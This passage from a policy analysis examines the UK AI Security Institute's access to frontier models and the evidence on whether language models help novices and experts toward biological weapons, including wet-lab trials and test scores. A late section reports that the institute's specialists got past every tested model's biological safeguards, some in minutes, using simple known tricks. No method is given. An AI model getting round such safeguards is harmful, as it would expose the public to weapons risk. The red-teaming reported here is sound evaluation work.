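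### The limits of voluntary access

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The arrangement dates from promises companies made to the Taskforce in June 2023. In the founding paper, officials said only that they would "seek" the same access for the institute.

The arrangement worked well for a long time. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release. But companies do not tell the institute how they train their models, so it has to infer a good deal from the models' behaviour.

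The public cannot easily check how complete the Institute's access to models is. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing.

The arrangement's main weakness became obvious that summer. On 12 June the American commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In September Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review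 amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that one official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is compatible with the institute's earlier access only if American officials had finished testing first.

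On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

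The September gap probably added little immediate danger of biological misuse, because Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and few would-be attackers could have used it. The larger problem is that the institute cannot provide early warning, as it is supposed to, if another government can delay its access. A British law would not solve this entirely, since American companies would still have to follow American orders.

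### What Labour kept and what it added

Labour kept the institute, its chair and the voluntary arrangement. When asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd gave much the same answer in October. By October 2026 the tone had changed a little, and Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit to new powers for the institute.

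Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) noted in a Carnegie Endowment commentary. He gave the minister for AI a seat in cabinet. The institute began in the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister.

Labour also kept the Conservatives' Biological Security Strategy, reported on its implementation in 2025, and connected it to AI much more directly than the Conservatives had in 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced on 24 October 2026 a separate lab that would build on the strategy. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Officials had left such defensive uses of AI out of the biological passage in their 2023 discussion paper.

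The government presented the lab as worth up to £300 million, but only £100 million is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £100 million each, mostly as computing power, credits for using their models and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and its work is separate from the institute's tests. Even so, the government will now depend on the same companies for access to models, for a large part of its new biological defences and, in Anthropic's case, possibly for some public services.

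Ministers were also planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis to prevent its misuse for weapons, according to *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Berita Harian.

### Did the summit cause the emphasis?

The Bletchley summit may have put biological weapons on the institute's agenda, but a government already worried about terrorism might have started testing AI for biological risks anyway. To judge between these explanations, it helps to ask separately why Britain has a large public institute for testing AI and why that institute studies biology.

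The summit can be credited more with shaping the institute than with creating it. Officials took the institute's scope partly from the summit and published the founding paper during it. In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government could name the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind as partners. But the Taskforce, its testing programme and the companies' promises of access all predated the summit. The New York Times traces the institute to Sunak's meeting with three AI executives in May 2023, before he had announced a summit.

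Sunak may be the common cause of the summit and the institute. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, about his later job at Anthropic, calls him the "driving force" behind the summit, and he also created the institute. Some of the people around him now lead it. Hogarth is still its chair, and Henry de Zoete, who arranged for the AI companies to brief the government, became its director in 2026. The summit probably gave Sunak a deadline and a reason to make the Taskforce permanent. It also made the institute harder to abolish, because other countries had copied it.

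The case that the summit caused the emphasis on biology is weaker. Officials had already named AI biosecurity as a risk in the March 2023 white paper. Biology had a minor place in the institute's founding paper and a leading one 15 months later, when a different party was in government. If the summit had been responsible, the emphasis should have been strongest in the founding paper and faded after Sunak's government lost office.

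The simplest version of the alternative also has problems. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 barely connected biological attack with AI, and in October officials put weapons last in their security assessment. The security services seem concerned now. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). But by then the institute had been working for three years, so his warning is poor evidence of what the security services would have concluded without it.

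Improvements in AI models may explain more of the institute's continued work on biological risk than either account. Kyle cited the rise in dangerous capabilities as a reason for the new focus, and the institute's funding depended on a continuing need for it. If chatbots had stopped improving in 2023, neither the summit nor a general fear of terrorism would have been a strong reason to hire virologists three years later.

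The United States is a rough comparison. President Biden included biological provisions in his executive order on AI two days before the summit, so a government could worry about the subject without hosting such a meeting. But the two cases are not independent, because American officials were talking to many of the same companies and preparing to attend the same summit. The difference in funding is clearer. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, while Britain's £360 million comes to nearly $70 million a year if it covers the seven years to 2030.

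Britain would therefore probably have started testing AI for biological risks even without the summit, once models became good enough at science. It might well have started later, with less money and mostly in secret. Dstl, which already works with the institute on dual-use science, would have been the obvious place for this work.

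## How the uplift claims of 2023 compare with later tests

British officials made three claims in October 2023 that researchers have since tested. They said that AI had so far made little difference to the biological threat, that better models could soon lower some of the barriers, and that laboratory work would remain a significant obstacle. The first claim was right about the models of the time. The second has come true for desk-based work. The third held up in the largest laboratory trial so far, but that trial used models from mid-2025.

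### The missing comparison with web search

Christopher Mouton and two colleagues at RAND published a comparison of language models with web search in January 2024, after the summit. Twelve teams of three people played the role of terrorists and planned a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Specialists then scored how likely each plan was to work.

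The teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and the teams with the other did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans had flaws serious enough to make success extremely unlikely.

With so few teams in each group, RAND could have distinguished only a very large effect from chance. The teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer. RAND therefore measured how much a chatbot helped with its safeguards on, which may be less than the underlying model could have helped without them.

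OpenAI dealt with the problem of refusals in a study it published the same month. It recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students with some training in the subject. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists' version was a research model that was more likely to answer sensitive questions. Graders marked the written answers out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it, while the students gained 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant.

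People with GPT-4 did better in all four comparisons OpenAI reported, even though the company had an obvious interest in finding its product harmless. The results suggest a small benefit, but 100 participants were too few to confirm it. The gains were larger for the people who already knew the most, although most of the worry in 2023 had been about novices.

Both studies fit the government's judgement that current systems had a limited impact. They are also compatible with the Bletchley roundtable's view that GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier", because neither was big enough to distinguish a slight effect from none. Both covered only written work, so neither could show what anyone would have managed in a laboratory.

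### Models against experts

Models improved quickly after that. One of the best-known measures is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, published with other researchers in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many with images. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties, with internet access, averaged 22% correct. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and outscored 94% of the experts, the result that METR (2026) cited.

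The AI Security Institute got similar results with questions it keeps private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute set its baselines mainly with people with doctorates in the relevant subjects. Models first beat these baselines on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, months after the summit.

| Test | Average expert score | Best models in 2025 |
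|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions | 22% | 44% |
| AISI biology questions, more than 280 | 38% | About 60% |
| AISI biology troubleshooting questions | 44% | A little over 80% |
| AISI troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts for the first time |

AISI reported that the models did "up to 60%" and "almost 90%" better than the experts on its question sets, so the second and third figures in the last column are converted from those percentages.

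The experts' scores look low because the questions are hard and specialists know narrow fields. This makes it easy to overestimate a model that outscores the experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored twice as high as the average expert but still got more than half the questions wrong.

None of these tests measures uplift. The institute came closer when it asked non-experts to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with the internet alone, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9.

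Odds are not probabilities, so what odds 4.7 times as high mean in practice depends on how many people could write feasible instructions with only the internet. If 20 in 100 could, 54 in 100 would be able to with a model. If only two in 100 could, about nine would. The institute's result is strong in either case. A rough calculation suggests that a range that narrow requires at least 130 sets of instructions from each group, though one person may have written several.

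Later studies of written work had similar results. In February 2026, another group of researchers reported that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on several biology tests as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

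Trained biologists also did better with a model's help. In a 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic asked 33 biologists with doctorates to plan their way through a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged that even the best plan was not fully workable.

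Officials were therefore right that better models would lower some barriers. In 2023 no one could show that a chatbot added anything beyond what a search engine offered. Within about two years, chatbots clearly gave more help than a search engine with understanding, planning and written instructions.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest test of whether that help carries over to practical work. Active Site, an American research organisation, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

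Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that represented the main steps in making a virus from genetic material. They received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. They were given goals but no instructions, had to work out which supplies to ask for, and could try as often as they liked. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

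The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Four people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Few people had expected this result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* covers predictions by subject specialists and by people with a record of accurate forecasting. They had expected about 27% of the group with AI to finish and 12% of the group without. Both groups finished at lower rates than predicted, and the group without AI did better.

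Because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, the trial was also much less informative than its size suggests, and chance could have hidden a real effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results from the trial favour AI:

- On growing and maintaining cells, the most successful of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 63% and was significant.
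- Those with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.
- At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people in the group with AI got that far.

When the researchers combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and a slight hindrance, but probably rules out a tripling. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports some confidence that there was no large effect, and signs of a modest one.

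Other laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard genetic engineering exercise, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The results tended to favour the AI group, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

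AISI was more positive about its own unpublished studies, reporting that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Active Site looked for the same link between use and success in its cell task and did not find it. Even where the link exists, the reason may be that people who are doing well have more reason to keep asking questions. A success rate with AI also does not measure uplift unless it is compared with the rate without AI.

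The third claim from 2023 therefore held up in its first serious test. More than 90% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks, even though someone else had paid for the laboratory and stocked it. The trial did not require them to find money, premises and materials or to join the steps together, as a real attacker would have to. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which Active Site allowed its participants to do.

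### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

A model can beat virologists on written questions and still give a beginner little help, partly because the beginner has to know what to ask. Experts write test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts are relevant, or that anything has gone wrong. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a photograph, though the models could have analyzed images of their cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys more tacit knowledge.

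Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Arithmetic also explains some of the gap, because help with the easier steps of a job adds few finishers while a harder step still stops most people. Suppose a job has three steps, and beginners have a 60% chance of managing the first, 20% the second and 50% the third. Six in 100 will finish. If an assistant raises the first figure to 80%, eight will finish. If it also raises the second to 60%, 24 will finish.

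Bad advice from the models was part of what held participants back in the trial. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, focused on a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and then assemble them. Choosing the pieces requires only a computer, so that step should have suited a language model well.

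According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench. The 12 who completed the task were 41% of that group, about twice the rate the original figures implied.

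If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and the other two would still have stopped many people. Even so, the reanalysis gives good reason not to attribute every failure to a lack of manual skill.

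The result may not hold for newer models. SecureBio and RAND found that models released in 2026 no longer made several of the earlier mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. Better models do not improve anyone's manual skill, but they can stop recommending the wrong materials. Novices using the newer models might therefore show a larger effect, but only a new trial could confirm it.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

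Researchers disagreed about what to conclude from such evidence well before the trial. In December 2024, Aidan Peppin and 12 colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the case that AI increases biological risk. They found the research on both language models that supply information and specialised biological tools immature, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. They concluded that existing systems did not pose an immediate risk and that policy needed better studies of the whole path from a model's answer to actual harm. Some of them worked for Cohere, which sells language models. One, Sara Hooker, had reviewed the British government's discussion paper.

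A few months later, Brent and McKelvey reached almost the opposite conclusion. They questioned three leading models from late 2024 about a difficult virology procedure and judged that all three could guide a user through it accurately. They think relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security, because words can convey most of the skill that matters.

Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence of harm before treating AI as a special danger, whereas Brent and McKelvey wanted evidence that a barrier to misuse worked before anyone relied on it. Their evidence also differs. Brent and McKelvey showed that models could produce good instructions, but did not test whether novices could follow them.

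Active Site's results partly support both sides. Peppin and colleagues were right that good answers from a model are weak evidence of what people will achieve. But the cell task supports Brent and McKelvey. The researchers had expected it to be hard because scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, yet over half of the novices completed it without a mentor or AI.

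In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists offer a way to make sense of this. They object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing, because some of it takes days to learn and some takes years.

| Skill | Time that SecureBio's scientists think it takes to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
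| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing unfamiliar failures | Years |

They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the skills near the top of the table. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year take part in an international genetic engineering competition.

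The table fits the trial fairly well, since people did best at a task that was mostly basic technique. The degrees are weaker evidence because students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes, and a secretive attacker may have none of these. Jia and colleagues estimated the times from their combined experience of about 60 years and did not time any novices. Very few of the trial's participants could carry out the whole core sequence after eight weeks. Nobody should say publicly whether the easiest dangerous project is easier than that sequence, so outsiders have to take SecureBio's main premise on trust.

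SecureBio also helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test and reanalyse the trial, and its co-founder Kevin Esvelt conceived the MIT classroom exercise that officials cited in 2023. One small organisation and its associates have therefore produced much of the evidence for taking the risk seriously. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to pay for Active Site's trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

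The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 other experts, is the best guide to wider opinion. It appeared in February 2026, the same month as the trial's results. The experts accepted that AI systems could provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, including help with laboratory procedures. They did not agree on a figure for the added risk, because it is hard to know how much practical obstacles still limit people. Their position is close to what British officials wrote in 2023, but the experts were much surer about what the models could do.

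### Agents and biological design tools

The trials with novices say nothing about biological design tools, which officials in 2023 expected language models to make more accessible.

AI agents can carry out long tasks on a computer without constant direction. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can run some design work from start to finish, whereas GPT-4 could only explain the steps to a user. GovAI expects this to open some tools to people without the training to use them, and to help experts as well, because an agent can try many more designs than a person could.

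The British institute has tested whether an agent could go further and build such a tool. In October 2026, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a limited description of a published biological tool, the data to train it, and a fixed amount of time and computing power, but no internet access. The agents reproduced some of the tools well but had limited success with a highly complex one. There was moderate evidence that they had partly remembered the openly available tools from their training, so the scores may exaggerate what they could do with an unfamiliar tool.

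Some developers publish a paper about a tool but restrict access to the tool itself to prevent misuse. That protection weakens if an AI agent can rebuild the tool from the paper. The researchers advised developers to be more careful about what they disclose.

UK AISI published a second study the same day, about tools that anyone can download. The institute found that removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data was an effective safeguard and did little damage to the model's other abilities, but that further training might undo it. According to the International AI Safety Report, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

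None of this work involved making anything. But officials mostly left narrow AI out of the discussion paper, and the work shows that this choice would be harder to defend now that a general-purpose agent can run narrow AI systems and sometimes rebuild them.

### Safeguards without proof

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including automated filters that check conversations for dangerous biological content and tighter security against theft of the model. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it had not established that it was.

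In a small trial by Anthropic, people with only the internet scored an average of 25% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. This 2.5-fold improvement was too large to dismiss, but the trial tested only written plans. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes months, and Anthropic would have had to delay the model or release it unprotected in the meantime.

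Unnecessary filters would annoy biologists and cost money, but Anthropic could relax them later. If it left out filters that turned out to be necessary, it could not take back information people had already obtained from the model. A company that considers missing filters much worse than unnecessary ones will reasonably act before it has proof. Active Site's results do not show that Anthropic was wrong, since they do not rule out a modest effect on novices and did not cover trained people.

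OpenAI followed the same reasoning in July 2025, when it applied stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind also took extra precautions that summer, when one of its Gemini models came close to the company's warning level. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models people can download, disclosed much less. Meta said it had run a trial with novices but did not publish the results, and DeepSeek published nothing about testing for biological threats.

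AISI's specialists needed 10 minutes to find a way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A novice would probably take far longer. But the institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and simple, widely known tricks still worked on some recent models. Downloadable models are the hardest to protect, because users can remove the safeguards.

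As expected, the filters also blocked requests from legitimate users. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85%, because so many had been harmless, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, but researchers in those fields can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos limited to organisations Anthropic has vetted.

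By then the company had also become more definite about the danger. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. This is a much stronger claim than British officials made in 2023, and stronger than anything the laboratory trials have shown. Anthropic was also judging its own product against thresholds it sets for itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for new weapons.

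Evidence from real users is only beginning to appear. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research with Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described them as the work of scientists. Such research can be dual-use, so the cases do not by themselves show that anyone meant harm. But they involved people who already had training, the group that gained most in OpenAI's 2024 study. No published trial has yet measured how much AI helps such people in a laboratory.
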